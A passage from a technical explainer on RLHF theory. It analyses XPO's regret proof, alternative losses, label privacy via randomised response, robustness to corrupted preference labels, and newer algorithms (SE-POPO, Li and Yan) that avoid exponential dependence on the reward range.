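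The factor exponential in 1/β comes from the choice of sampler. The proof requires the past error on pairs with one response from π_i and one from ν, but VPO's labels compare two responses from π_i. Cen and colleagues bound the error on the first kind of pair by multiplying the error on the second by the largest value of ν(ỹ)/π_i(ỹ). When rewards lie between −C and C, each policy gives every response at least exp(−2C/β) times its reference probability. The ratio is therefore at most κ · exp(2C/β), where κ is the largest ratio of ν to the reference. With C = 1, β = 0.1 and κ = 1, this limit is about 485 million. The regret bound given earlier contains the square root of the limit, √κ · exp(C/β). The other exponential factor in the regret bound, exp(2C), comes from the sigmoid.

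The same factor makes the theorem prescribe very little exploration. For T = 10,000, with the same values and d = 1, the weight w on the optimal value is about 0.0002. Raising the optimal value by 1 then offsets an increase of only 0.0002 in the total log loss.

If annotators instead compared one response from π_i with one from ν, the transfer would be unnecessary, and both κ and exp(C/β) would disappear from this step. XPO's better dependence on β therefore comes from its sampler, not from the generality of its policy class. However, one response in every pair then comes from the reference and never improves during training, while in VPO both responses improve with the policy.

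## Does the proof still work when log loss is replaced by another estimator?

XPO's regret proof uses log loss only to show that a policy that fits the labels nearly as well as π⋆ also predicts rewards well on the pairs annotators have compared. Any loss with this property can replace log loss without changing the rest of the proof. Square loss has this property, and Weng and colleagues use both losses to extend XPO to labels that annotators randomise for privacy or that an attacker falsifies.

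### The inequality that the proof needs

Let L_t(π) be the loss of π on the labels from before round t. As before, P_t(π) is the accumulated squared error of its implied rewards on the pairs from those rounds. The proof needs a multiplier K and a slack ξ_t such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P_t(π) ≤ K · [ L_t(π) − L_t(π⋆) + ξ_t ]

for every policy π in Π and every round t up to T. The difference L_t(π) − L_t(π⋆) is the excess loss of π.

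The inequality has to cover the whole class at once because the algorithm uses the labels to choose π_t.

The excess loss appears on the right-hand side because the bonus can make XPO choose a policy that fits the labels worse than π⋆ does. Apart from sampling noise, the excess loss of π_t is at most α(t − 1)/β times O(π_t), the overestimate that the regret decomposition subtracts from the shortfall.

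Repeating the last steps of the proof with K and ξ_T in place of G² and Λ gives α = β · √( ξ_T / (K · C_cov · T) ). Up to constants and smaller terms, the average gap is then at most

log T · √( K · C_cov · ξ_T / T ).

### The proof for log loss

Let z_i = +1 if the current policy's response wins in round i, and z_i = −1 if the reference's response wins. Let P_π(z) be the probability of label z under π's implied rewards, and let p_π = P_π(+1). P⋆ and p⋆ are the corresponding true probabilities.

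The labels are not independent, because earlier labels affect which responses the policy produces later. Xie and colleagues therefore use a martingale version of the Chernoff bound. For a fixed policy π, let

X_i = ½ log( P⋆(z_i) / P_π(z_i) ),

which is half its excess log loss on one label. Let E_i be the average over everything that can happen in round i, given the earlier rounds. Multiply the ratios exp(−X_i) / E_i[exp(−X_i)] over the first n rounds. Each ratio has average 1 whatever happened before, so the product also has average 1. A non-negative product of this kind ever exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all n at once,

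Σ −log E_i[ exp(−X_i) ] ≤ Σ X_i + log(1/δ).

The left-hand side turns out to measure the distance between P_π and P⋆. Because the labels come from P⋆, the average of exp(−X_i) over the label is

Σ_z P⋆(z) · √( P_π(z)/P⋆(z) ) = Σ_z √( P_π(z) · P⋆(z) ) = 1 − H²/2,

where H² = Σ_z ( √P_π(z) − √P⋆(z) )² is the squared Hellinger distance. Since −log(1 − u) ≥ u, the left-hand side is at least half the accumulated average of H². Using δ/|Π| in place of δ covers all the policies together. Finally, (p_π − p⋆)² is at most H², so doubling both sides gives

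Σ E[ (p_π − p⋆)² ] ≤ L(π) − L(π⋆) + 2 log( |Π|/δ ).

In the two-response example, suppose again that A and B are equally good. The A-policy predicts that A wins 62% of comparisons, so its squared error is 0.015 per comparison. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, the slack is 2 log 40, or 7.4. The accumulated error exceeds this after about 490 comparisons, and from then on the A-policy must have the higher loss. A direct calculation gave about 200 comparisons, so the general inequality is loose by a factor of only about 2.5 here.

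### Where exp(2R_max) comes from

The factor G converts these errors in win probability into the reward errors that P_t measures. It is large because the sigmoid is nearly flat far from zero.

Let x be the reward difference that π implies for a pair, and let x⋆ be the true difference, which lies between −R_max and R_max. Xie and colleagues assume R_max ≥ 1 and consider two cases.

- If |x| is at most 2R_max, the slope of the sigmoid between x and x⋆ is at least exp(−2R_max)/4. The reward error is then at most 4 · exp(2R_max) times the probability error.
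- If |x| is larger, the two probabilities differ by at least σ(2R_max) − σ(R_max), which is at least exp(−R_max)/8. The reward error is at most about V_max + R_max, so it is at most 8 · (V_max + R_max) · exp(R_max) times the probability error.

The factor G = 8 · (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) covers both cases. Squaring it gives K = G² for log loss.

The exponent 2R_max therefore depends on where the proof divides the cases. Dividing at R_max + 1 gives exp(R_max) in both cases, with a constant of about 11 instead of 8. Each extra unit of R_max would multiply the number of labels by about 7.4 instead of 55. This change can't remove the exponential, because the slope at R_max is about exp(−R_max).

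G is also a loose bound when rewards are small. With R_max = 1 and V_max = 0.375, G is 81. In the two-response example, a reward error of 0.5 causes a probability error of 0.122, so the ratio is only 4.1. Because the required number of labels grows with G squared, this step alone makes the theorem require about 400 times as many labels.

### The proof for square loss

Square loss, Σ (h_π − z_i)², compares each label z_i with its predicted average, h_π = 2p_π − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove the required inequality for both losses in an appendix to *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on learning from rewards that arrive only at the end of a task.

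With h⋆ = 2p⋆ − 1, the excess square loss on one label is

W_i = (h_π − z_i)² − (h⋆ − z_i)² = (h_π − h⋆)² + 2(h_π − h⋆)(h⋆ − z_i).

The last term averages to zero because h⋆ is the true mean of the label, so the mean of W_i is d_i, the average of (h_π − h⋆)² in round i. The mean of W_i² is at most 8d_i because the predictions and labels all lie between −1 and 1. The excess loss of a policy that is only slightly wrong therefore has a small mean and a small variance.

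Freedman's inequality uses this fact. For random terms that average to zero given the past and never exceed C, it bounds their sum by λ times the sum of their mean squares plus log(1/δ)/λ, for any λ up to 1/C. Applying it to d_i − W_i with λ = 1/16 and covering all policies gives

½ Σ d_i ≤ L(π) − L(π⋆) + 16 log( |Π|/δ ).

Because h_π − h⋆ is twice p_π − p⋆, this is equivalent to

Σ E[ (p_π − p⋆)² ] ≤ ½ · [ L(π) − L(π⋆) ] + 8 log( |Π|/δ ).

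The square-loss result differs from the log-loss result only in its constants. The conversion to rewards is the same, so K is still of order G² and the slack is still of order Λ.

The two proofs need different assumptions, however. The log-loss proof allows the loss to be arbitrarily large, but the labels must follow P⋆ exactly. The square-loss proof needs bounded labels and predictions, but it uses only the mean of the label and tolerates an error in that mean. Chen and colleagues show that if the best function in the class is wrong by at most ζ everywhere, the slack grows by only 4nζ² after n labels.

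Infinite function classes are also easier to cover with square loss, because two functions count as close if their predictions are close. The log-loss version requires their log-probabilities to be close. For example, win probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 differ by 0.001, but their logarithms differ by 0.69.

Log loss has an advantage when one response nearly always wins. If the true win probability is 0.01 and a policy predicts 0.04, the squared probability error is 0.0009, while H² is 0.010, about 11 times as large. XPO's proof loses this advantage when it replaces H² with (p_π − p⋆)².

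### Labels that annotators randomise for privacy

A preference can reveal something private, such as a political view or an attitude to financial risk. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965, protects the annotator by sometimes reversing the label before the learner receives it. From here on, ε is the privacy level instead of the target gap. Randomised response reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise.

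Any report is then at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other. This guarantee is called local differential privacy because it protects the labels even from the learner. At ε = 1, the randomiser reverses 27% of labels, and this share approaches 50% as ε approaches 0. Only the labels are private, since the learner still sees the prompts and responses. The final choice among XPO's policies must also use randomised validation labels.

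Randomisation shrinks the average label by the factor

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

Because of this, ordinary DPO would underestimate the difference in reward. If the true difference is 1, the better response wins 73% of honest comparisons but only 61% of the reported ones at ε = 1, so DPO with unlimited labels would estimate a difference of 0.43.

Weng and colleagues correct the predictions instead of the labels. If π predicts label z with probability P_π(z), the randomiser reports z with probability

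P̃_π(z) = P_π(z)/c(ε) + 1/(1 + e^ε).

Their algorithm, PrivXPO, fits this probability by log loss. Its next policy minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i) − Σ log P̃_π(z_i).

The printed version multiplies the second sum by c(ε)² and uses a correspondingly larger coefficient on the first, which selects the same policy.

The proof is short. The reported labels really do follow P̃⋆, so the log-loss inequality applies to P̃_π and P̃⋆. The difference between these two is 1/c(ε) times the difference between p_π and p⋆. Multiplying by c(ε)² therefore gives Lemma 3.1:

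Σ E[ (p_π − p⋆)² ] ≤ c(ε)² · [ L(π) − L(π⋆) + 2 log( |Π|/δ ) ],

where L is now the loss with P̃_π. K becomes c(ε)²G² and the slack is unchanged, so XPO's bound on the gap grows by the factor c(ε). This is Theorem 4.9. The matching coefficient α is XPO's divided by c(ε).

| Privacy level ε | Share of labels reversed | Factor on the error, c(ε) | Factor on the labels needed, c(ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
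| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.16 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.08 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 48% | 20.0 | 401 |

No method can improve the dependence on c(ε), because estimating even a single average from randomised labels has the same dependence. In 2024, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan obtained only a slower rate for the likelihood estimator and proposed a "debiased" log loss to replace it. Lemma 3.1 shows that the slower rate came from their analysis, not from the estimator.

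Weng and colleagues also compared the three losses (their log loss, the debiased log loss and square loss) in a small offline experiment. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,442 safety comparisons with ε = 0.5 and used Llama 3 70B to judge the results. With each loss, the trained model beat its starting point in 61% to 62% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of two to three points across five runs. These results are consistent with equal win rates, but the experiment could not have detected a small difference. It also did not test either of their online algorithms.

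### Labels that someone falsifies

Labels can also be wrong because an annotator is malicious or a recording system fails. Peter Huber's 1964 corruption model covers both cases. With probability q < 1/2, the label comes from an arbitrary distribution instead of the honest one. In the online setting, an attacker may choose this distribution based on all earlier rounds, but can't look at the honest label before deciding whether to replace it.

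When labels are both randomised and corrupted, the order matters because the learner multiplies each reported label by c(ε) to undo the shrinkage from randomisation. If corruption came first, as when a dishonest annotator's software still randomises answers, the false labels have shrunk too, and the multiplication only restores them. If it came second, as when someone tampers with the reports on their way to the learner, the false labels are still at full strength, and the multiplication magnifies them.

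Let b be the resulting error in the mean of the rescaled label. Corruption before randomisation gives b ≤ 2q, and corruption after it gives b ≤ 2c(ε)q. In the square-loss proof, this error changes the mean of W_i by at most 2b · |h_π − h⋆|, which is at most

½(h_π − h⋆)² + 2b².

The first part is half of the quantity that the proof is trying to bound, so it costs only a constant. What remains is an error of 2b² per label. The rescaled labels also have a range c(ε) times as wide, which multiplies the logarithmic term by c(ε)². Up to constants, this gives Lemma 3.3:

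Σ E[ (h_π − h⋆)² ] ≤ L_sq(π) − L_sq(π⋆) + c(ε)² · log( |Π|/δ ) + n·q² if corruption comes first,

Σ E[ (h_π − h⋆)² ] ≤ L_sq(π) − L_sq(π⋆) + c(ε)² · log( |Π|/δ ) + n·c(ε)²·q² if randomisation comes first,

where L_sq(π) = Σ ( h_π − c(ε)z_i )² is the same loss in both cases.

### SquareXPO

SquareXPO uses this loss in place of XPO's log loss. The policy for the next round minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i) + Σ ( h_π − c(ε)z_i )².

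Weng and colleagues print SquareXPO with a minus sign before the squared loss, which would favour policies that fit the labels badly. The minus sign is correct in PrivXPO, where it precedes a log-likelihood. The proof for SquareXPO bounds the prediction error by the excess squared loss, so it needs a plus sign.

Substituting the lemma into the general bound gives Theorem 5.4. Up to constants, SquareXPO's final-policy gap is at most

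(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √C_cov · log T · ( c(ε) · √(Λ/T) + q )

if corruption comes first, with c(ε)q in place of q if randomisation comes first. The bounds for all the cases differ only in K and the slack:

| Loss and labels | K | Slack after T rounds | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, honest labels | G² | Λ | √(Λ/T) |
| Log loss, randomised | c²G² | Λ | c√(Λ/T) |
| Square loss, randomised | G² | c²Λ | c√(Λ/T) |
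| Square loss, corrupted then randomised | G² | c²Λ + Tq² | c√(Λ/T) + q |
| Square loss, randomised then corrupted | G² | c²Λ + Tc²q² | c√(Λ/T) + cq |

The term with q doesn't shrink as T grows, so the bound on regret grows in proportion to T. At q = 0.05 and ε = 1, that term is proportional to 0.05 if corruption comes before randomisation and to 0.108 if it comes after.

The squared loss depends on neither q nor the order, but the right α depends on both because it contains the slack. An α chosen as if no labels were false is too small for the bonus to overcome false labels that keep making a poor policy look good. With two candidate policies, no randomisation, q = 0.05 and a million rounds, such an α makes the corruption term in the bound about 12 times as large. To obtain the stated guarantee, a developer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how many labels are false.

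### How much harm false labels can do

Some error is unavoidable when some labels are corrupted. Suppose response A wins 52.6% of honest comparisons with B, and an attacker who controls 5% of the labels always votes for B. The learner then sees A win 50% of the time, as it would if the two were equally good and nobody interfered, so no number of labels can distinguish a reward difference of 0.105 from zero. If the attacker acts after randomisation at ε = 1, A could win 55.7% of honest comparisons and still win only 50% of the reported ones, which raises the undetectable difference to 0.229.

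When β is small, an undetectable difference in reward can cause regret of the same order, and Weng and colleagues cite matching lower bounds from simpler problems. When β is large, a reward error of size ζ causes regret of at most ζ²/(2β), so the unavoidable regret is smaller. For that case they state faster rates with a corruption term proportional to q²/(βT), but it should be proportional to q²/β, because the corruption term in their lemma grows with the number of labels. The example of the undetectable difference also rules out a term that vanishes as labels accumulate, as theirs would.

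The floor in Theorem 5.4 is often too high to be informative in practice. In the two-response example with β = 0.01, where A is better and the reference falls short by 0.375, the factor multiplying q is about 14 even without log T and the unspecified constant. At q = 0.05 the floor is therefore about 0.7, which is more than any policy in the class can lose.

The actual learner is much harder to mislead. Honest annotators prefer A in 62% of comparisons, the reference predicts 50%, and square loss selects whichever prediction is closer to the observed rate. Even without help from the bonus, the attacker must control about 9.8% of the labels to make the reference fit better. If the attacker acts after randomisation at ε = 1, about 5.1% is enough.

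### From √q to q in the offline method

The square loss in SquareXPO comes from SquareχPO, an offline algorithm. In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from the method of Huang and colleagues, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily, and replaced its log loss with a squared error on probabilities, known as the Brier score.

For n labels, the original theorem bounded the gap by a coverage factor times

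c(ε) · √( log|Π| / n ) + √q

if corruption comes first, with √(c(ε)q) as the last term if randomisation does. Weng and colleagues leave the algorithm unchanged and improve the two floors to q and c(ε)q. At q = 0.05 and ε = 1, the floors fall from 0.224 to 0.05 and from 0.329 to 0.108, before multiplication by the coverage factor.

The improvement comes from the step that leaves an error of 2b² per label. Bounding |h_π − h⋆| by a constant in that step would leave an error proportional to b, and taking the square root would then give a floor of √q. Zhou and colleagues had suggested that the structure of Huber's model would allow q² in place of q in their lemma.

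Zhou and colleagues also use the bounded loss for a weaker kind of privacy, in which a trusted learner sees the true labels but must not reveal them through the trained policy. Changing one comparison alters the squared loss of any policy by at most 4, so the learner can protect each comparison by drawing a policy at random with probability proportional to exp(−ε · loss/8). The privacy factor is 1 + 1/√ε, which is 4.2 at ε = 0.1, compared with 20 for randomised response. Drawing from this distribution is impractical for a large policy class, and they present the result as a benchmark.

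### Can log loss handle corruption?

Weng and colleagues prove their corruption results only for square loss because log loss has no upper limit. A policy that is almost certain of the honest label incurs a very large loss when the label is false. XPO's density-ratio condition limits the loss on one label to about 2V_max, but the clipping in XPO's experiment implies a V_max of 50, so the limit there is about 100. Weng and colleagues describe the log-loss case as an open problem.

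A partial answer follows from the Chernoff argument above, although their paper does not include it. With corruption, the label distribution is (1 − q)P⋆ + qB⋆, where B⋆ is the attacker's distribution. The average of exp(−X_i) is then

1 − H²/2 + q · Σ_z ( B⋆(z) − P⋆(z) ) · ( √( P_π(z)/P⋆(z) ) − 1 ).

Let m be the smallest probability that P⋆ gives to either label. The new term is at most 2qH/√m, which is at most H²/4 + 4q²/m. As with square loss, half of the useful term remains, and the slack grows by an amount proportional to nq²/m.

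The large losses of bad policies don't weaken this argument, because they only make those policies less likely to be selected. The argument depends on how much the false labels count against π⋆, whose loss on any one label is at most log(1 + exp(R_max)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, 1/m is at most 1 + exp(R_max). The floor for log loss is therefore larger than the floor for square loss by a factor of about 1.9 at R_max = 1 and 12 at R_max = 5. This calculation doesn't settle whether log loss can match square loss when rewards are large.

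### What another loss would have to satisfy

For the proof to work, the true policy π⋆ must minimise the expected loss, and the expected excess loss of any other policy must grow at least in proportion to its squared error. Hinge loss, which the alignment method SLiC uses according to Zhou and colleagues, does not meet these conditions. In its standard form, the loss on a label z is max(0, 1 − z·x), where x is the implied reward difference. If the true difference is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.88 at x = 0.5 and 0.76 at x = 1. More labels would therefore make the learner more confident in a reward difference twice as large as the true one.

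Square loss also fails if it compares the label with the wrong quantity. IPO, another alternative to DPO, applies square loss directly to the implied reward difference, without the sigmoid. The best fit is then proportional to the average label, 2p⋆ − 1. True differences of 1 and 3 give average labels of 0.46 and 0.91, so the larger difference appears to be only about twice the smaller one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, π⋆ therefore does not minimise this loss.

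The noise in the excess loss must also shrink as the policy approaches π⋆. Both proofs above need this to keep the slack at log(|Π|/δ) however many labels arrive. If a proof assumed only that each term is bounded, the slack would grow as √T. The general bound on the gap would then shrink as T^(−1/4) instead of T^(−1/2), and halving the target gap would require 16 times as many labels instead of four times as many.

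## Why do the bounds grow exponentially with the reward range, and can this be avoided?

When one response nearly always beats another, the labels give little information about how much better it is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons if the reward difference is 5 and 99.8% if it is 6. Annotators have to compare such a pair hundreds of times before the weaker response wins a few times. For this reason, the number of labels in XPO's theorem includes a factor of exp(4R_max). Raising R_max from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by e^16, or about 9 million, through this factor alone.

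Two papers from 2025 prove guarantees without a factor exp(R_max), although Xie and colleagues called this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Both papers keep that model but change which responses the annotators compare.

Large reward ranges are common. For example, they arise when a question has a single correct answer and annotators almost always recognise it. In Zhang and colleagues' DEPO experiments, training raised the average reward on one set of prompts from −7.9 to 0.7, as scored by the model that supplied the labels. If those labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, R_max is at least 8.6. At R_max = 8.6, the exponential factor in XPO's bound is about 16 trillion times as large as at R_max = 1.

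### How much of the exponential is unavoidable

If the better response wins with probability p, estimating the reward difference to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 4/(p(1 − p)) labels on that pair.

| Reward difference | Weaker response wins | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 602 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 88,000 |

Raising the reward difference from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of labels needed by 30, while XPO's factor of exp(4R_max) grows 9 million times as R_max rises over the same range. Most of that growth therefore comes from XPO's proof. Dividing the cases in the proof differently, as described earlier, reduces the factor to exp(2R_max), which grows about 3,000 times between R_max = 1 and R_max = 5. The rest of the excess arises because the proof measures errors in win probability without allowing for the small variance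 of one-sided comparisons.

Gen Li and Yuling Yan avoid this loss in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They show that an error of size δ in the reward difference changes the label distribution by a KL divergence of at least ¼ · p(1 − p) · min(|δ|, δ²). This introduces a factor proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about exp(R_max) at worst.

That remaining factor depends on which pair of responses is compared. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 10, 9 and 0. If annotators compare A with B directly, A wins 73% of the time, and the majority of 21 labels identifies A as better with about 99% probability. If they instead compare each with C, then C beats A once in 22,000 comparisons and B once in 8,100, so ranking A above B takes tens of thousands of labels. XPO always draws the second response from the reference policy, so its comparisons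 become more one-sided as the current policy improves.

### SE-POPO's bonus

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces both the bonus and the second sampler. The goal is a final policy with a high average reward, without the KL penalty. Let y⋆ be the response with the highest reward for a prompt.

The inner algorithm, POPO, uses a fixed second sampler π_sam. In each round, annotators compare a response from the current policy with one from π_sam, and the next policy minimises

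DPO loss − w · E[ σ( β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ) ],

where y comes from π, y′ comes from π_sam and w > 0 is a weight. The bonus is the policy's win rate against the sampler, as predicted by its own implied reward. If the implied lead over the sampler rises from 5 to 10, a bonus based on reward grows by 5, but this one grows by only 0.007. The learner therefore gains little from optimism about differences that labels can barely measure.

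POPO's theorem, like DEPO's, bounds the preference regret, here the sum of P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) over the rounds. After T rounds it is at most, up to constants,

√( dT · log(T/d) · log(|𝓡|/δ) ) + βT · C_KL.

Here 𝓡 is the reward class, and C_KL is the KL divergence of a policy that always answers y⋆ from the reference policy. The bound contains no exponential factor because labels measure win probabilities directly, so the proof never converts them into rewards. The bound requires w to be of order √( T · log(|𝓡|/δ) / d ), up to logarithmic factors, but the paper prints the reciprocal.

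The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features, which is restrictive because the Bradley-Terry model passes rewards through a sigmoid. An appendix replaces d with a coefficient similar to the SEC. Errors in win probability never exceed 1, so the potential argument in XPO's proof bounds this coefficient by the coverability, up to a logarithmic factor.

### From win rates to rewards

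Low preference regret can hide a large shortfall in reward. If y′, y and y⋆ have rewards 0, 9 and 10, the win rates of y and y⋆ against y′ differ by only 0.00008. Chen and colleagues show that this happens only when y is already far better than y′. Their preference-to-reward lemma states that if r(y) − r(y′) ≤ 1, then

r(y⋆) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ].

The proof takes R_max ≥ 1. Under the lemma's condition, y beats y′ with probability at most 0.73, which leaves three cases.

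- If y⋆ beats y′ with probability at least 0.8, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05. The reward gap is at most R_max, so it is at most 20R_max times that difference.
- If y beats y′ with probability at most 0.45, the win probabilities again differ by at least 0.05, because y⋆ is at least as good as y′ and wins at least half the time.
- Otherwise, the rewards of y and y⋆ are both between 0.5 below and 1.5 above that of y′. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.149 there, so the reward gap is at most 7 times the difference in win probability.

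With a good sampler, POPO's guarantee therefore implies a guarantee on reward that is weaker by a factor proportional to R_max. The reference policy may be a poor sampler, so SE-POPO improves the sampler over ⌈R_max⌉ intervals of T rounds each. The first interval runs POPO against the reference policy, and each later interval runs it against the policy returned by the previous one. The returned policy picks one of that interval's T policies at random for each answer.

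Suppose, for example, that every policy gives a single response, the reference policy's response has a reward 10 below the best, and each interval brings the win rate within 0.05 of the best possible.

| Interval | Sampler's shortfall | Minimum gain over the sampler | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

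If the reference remained the sampler, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.3 would require a win rate within 0.000016 of the best possible. With a guarantee that shrinks as 1/√T, this would take about 10 million times as many labels as one interval in the table.

### Where the seventh power comes from

Real policies give varied responses, so some responses can fall behind this schedule. After k intervals, the proof tracks the share of responses whose reward is more than R_max − k below the best. Let u be POPO's average preference regret per round. By the lemma, each interval adds at most a constant multiple of R_max · u to this share, so by the last interval the share is at most of order R_max² · u. Each of these responses can fall short of the best reward by up to R_max, so the final shortfall is at most of order R_max³ · u.

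Since u shrinks as 1/√T, a target gap g needs a number of rounds per interval proportional to R_max⁶/g². Multiplying by the number of intervals gives Theorem 4.5. With β shrinking faster than 1/√T, SE-POPO needs about

d · R_max⁷ · log(|𝓡|/δ) / g²

labels, up to logarithmic factors. The table compares this growth with the exponential factors in XPO's bound. Each entry is relative to R_max = 1.

| R_max | XPO as stated, exp(4R_max) | XPO with the sharper case division, exp(2R_max) | SE-POPO, R_max⁷ |
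|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 8.9 million | 3,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 4.3 × 10¹⁵ | 66 million | 10 million |

XPO's bound also contains (V_max + R_max)², which adds a factor of up to 25 at R_max = 5 and 100 at R_max = 10 if V_max grows in proportion. The polynomial bound is therefore much better for large rewards, but not always for moderate ones.

The condition on β also matters because, for a fixed β, the proof leaves a shortfall of order β · R_max³ · C_KL that more labels cannot remove. With β = 0.1, R_max = 5 and C_KL = 1, this is 12.5, which is more than any policy can lose. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at the usual settings of β.

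Chen and colleagues also simplified the bonus for practical use, because estimating the original requires new samples from the policy throughout training. They keep only the part that depends on the sampler's response, σ( −β log( π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ) ). Like XPO's bonus, this rewards a policy for making the sampler's responses less probable. They show that this simplification changes only the KL term of the preference regret bound.

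They tested the effect of the second sampler separately, using iterative DPO without a bonus. After three iterations, the model beat its starting point in 91% of comparisons when both training responses came from the current policy, and in 89% when one came from the initial policy. The average rewards differed much more, by 2.6, which is consistent with win rates against a weak opponent masking differences in reward.

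The table lists a higher average reward for training with the initial policy, but the text describes the opposite, and the main results suggest that two of the table's entries are swapped. Zhang and colleagues report a similar comparison for DEPO, with an average reward of 0.21 for the current policy and −2.63 for the alternative. Two of their figures also appear in the earlier paper, so their comparison may not be independent evidence.

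### Lower bounds for two sampling rules

Li and Yan use the two problems introduced earlier, each with three responses, to prove that poor comparisons can cause exponential delays. In the problem for VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, the first pair misses the best response with probability 4/9. Later policies then almost never produce it, and the probability that it stays absent for ½ · exp(R_max/β) rounds, with two draws in each, is about 1/e. Multiplying this by 4/9 gives the 16% in their proposition.

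At β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, such a run loses at least about 0.93 per round for 11,000 rounds. R_max is the range that the reward class permits, while the true range is 1. Allowing rewards up to 2 would extend this period to 243 million rounds, even if the true rewards stayed the same.

The other problem, for a fixed reference sampler such as XPO's, has two rare good responses whose rewards differ by 2, and a common one with reward 0. Take R_max = 10 and a reference that gives each good response a probability of 1/κ, with κ = 11,000, or about ½ · exp(R_max). Over 11,000 rounds, two things can keep the learner from telling the good responses apart:

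- The reference's response is the worst one in every round. This has probability (1 − 2/κ)^κ, or about 13.5%.
- That response never wins. If the policy gives the two good responses equally often, it wins about 2.1 times on average, so the probability of no wins is about 12%.

Together these have a probability of about 1.7%, close to the 1/64 in the proposition. The current policy then wins every labelled comparison. Log loss and the bonus both favour giving the two good responses the maximum reward, so the policy keeps producing them equally often.

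The resulting shortfall is 0.38 per round at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1, well above the 0.01 that the proposition guarantees. Direct comparisons would quickly identify the better response, since it wins 88% of them and the majority of five labels is right 98.6% of the time.

This result is consistent with XPO's theorem because the theorem gives no useful guarantee over the first ½ · exp(R_max) rounds. At the end of that period, its factor exp(2R_max)/√T is still at least √2 · exp(1.5R_max), which is 4.6 million at R_max = 10, before multiplication by V_max + R_max. The example shows that a fixed reference sampler can need about exp(R_max) labels, while XPO's theorem guarantees success after a number proportional to exp(4R_max). The true exponent for this sampling rule could lie anywhere between R_max and 4R_max.

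The delay also occurs only when the reference policy is poor. If κ were 100, the proposition would cover only 100 rounds, because the reference policy would soon generate one of the good responses for comparison.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan avoid both failures by comparing a response from the current policy π_t with one from the previous policy π_{t−1}. They keep the objective of global optimism, log loss − w · J⋆(r), but let w grow during training and use π_t in place of a fixed ν. Like SE-POPO, their method uses a second sampler that improves during training, but its bonus is based on reward, unlike SE-POPO's.

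The method doesn't need to measure large reward differences accurately. Once the labels show that one response is much better than another, the policy rarely produces the worse one, so errors in estimating the difference have little effect. The following calculation makes this precise and explains the growth of the regret. It omits constants and factors that depend on the reward range or the number of responses.

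Suppose annotators have compared a good response y₊ with a much worse response y₋ a total of n times, and w is the final weight on J⋆. The labels then force the learned reward to satisfy exp( r(y₋) − r(y₊) ) ≤ w/n. If the reference gives y₋ at most κ times the probability of y₊, the policy does so by a factor of at most κ · (w/n)^(1/β). Over T rounds, the number of comparisons between them therefore satisfies

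n ≤ T · κ · (w/n)^(1/β), which gives n ≤ (κT)^(β/(β+1)) · w^(1/(β+1)).

These comparisons add regret in proportion to n. Sampling noise adds about T/w, because noisy labels can keep a poor policy in use when the weight w on optimism is small. Ignoring κ, the two contributions are equal when w = T^(1/(β+2)), and each is then T^((β+1)/(β+2)).

The full bound assumes that whenever annotators prefer y₊ to y₋ by odds of at least τ, the reference gives y₊ at least 1/κ times the probability of y₋. Under this assumption, the regret is at most

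( τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)) ) · poly(number of responses, R_max, log T).

If we consider only the power of T and ignore other factors, reaching an average gap of 0.01 takes about 16,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and a million at β = 1, compared with 10,000 when regret is of order √T.

The factor κ^β can itself be exponential in the reward range. It equals exp(β log κ), where β log κ is the KL penalty for always giving a response whose reference probability is 1/κ. Such a response can be worth its penalty as long as β log κ is below R_max, so κ^β can approach exp(R_max) in relevant problems. In many other problems, κ^β is small. With κ = 11,000, it is about 2.5 at β = 0.1 but 11,000 at β = 1. The proof gives somewhat smaller powers of κ, but they are still exponential in the penalty.

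The polynomial factors are also large. With three responses, R_max = 10, β = 0.1, and both κ^β and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound on the average gap stays above 10 for about 100 billion rounds. XPO's bound stays above 10 for more than 10¹⁷ rounds.

### Two claims to be first

Both papers present their result as the first polynomial guarantee of its kind. The claims are compatible because the guarantees differ.

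| | SE-POPO | Li and Yan's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Average reward | Average reward minus the KL penalty |
| What the theorem bounds | Shortfall of the final policy | Regret of every policy used |
| Setting | Many prompts, with win probabilities linear in d features or a bounded SEC-like coefficient | One prompt and a finite list of responses |
| Second sampler | Output of the previous interval | Previous policy |
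| Main result | R_max⁷/g² labels | Regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) |

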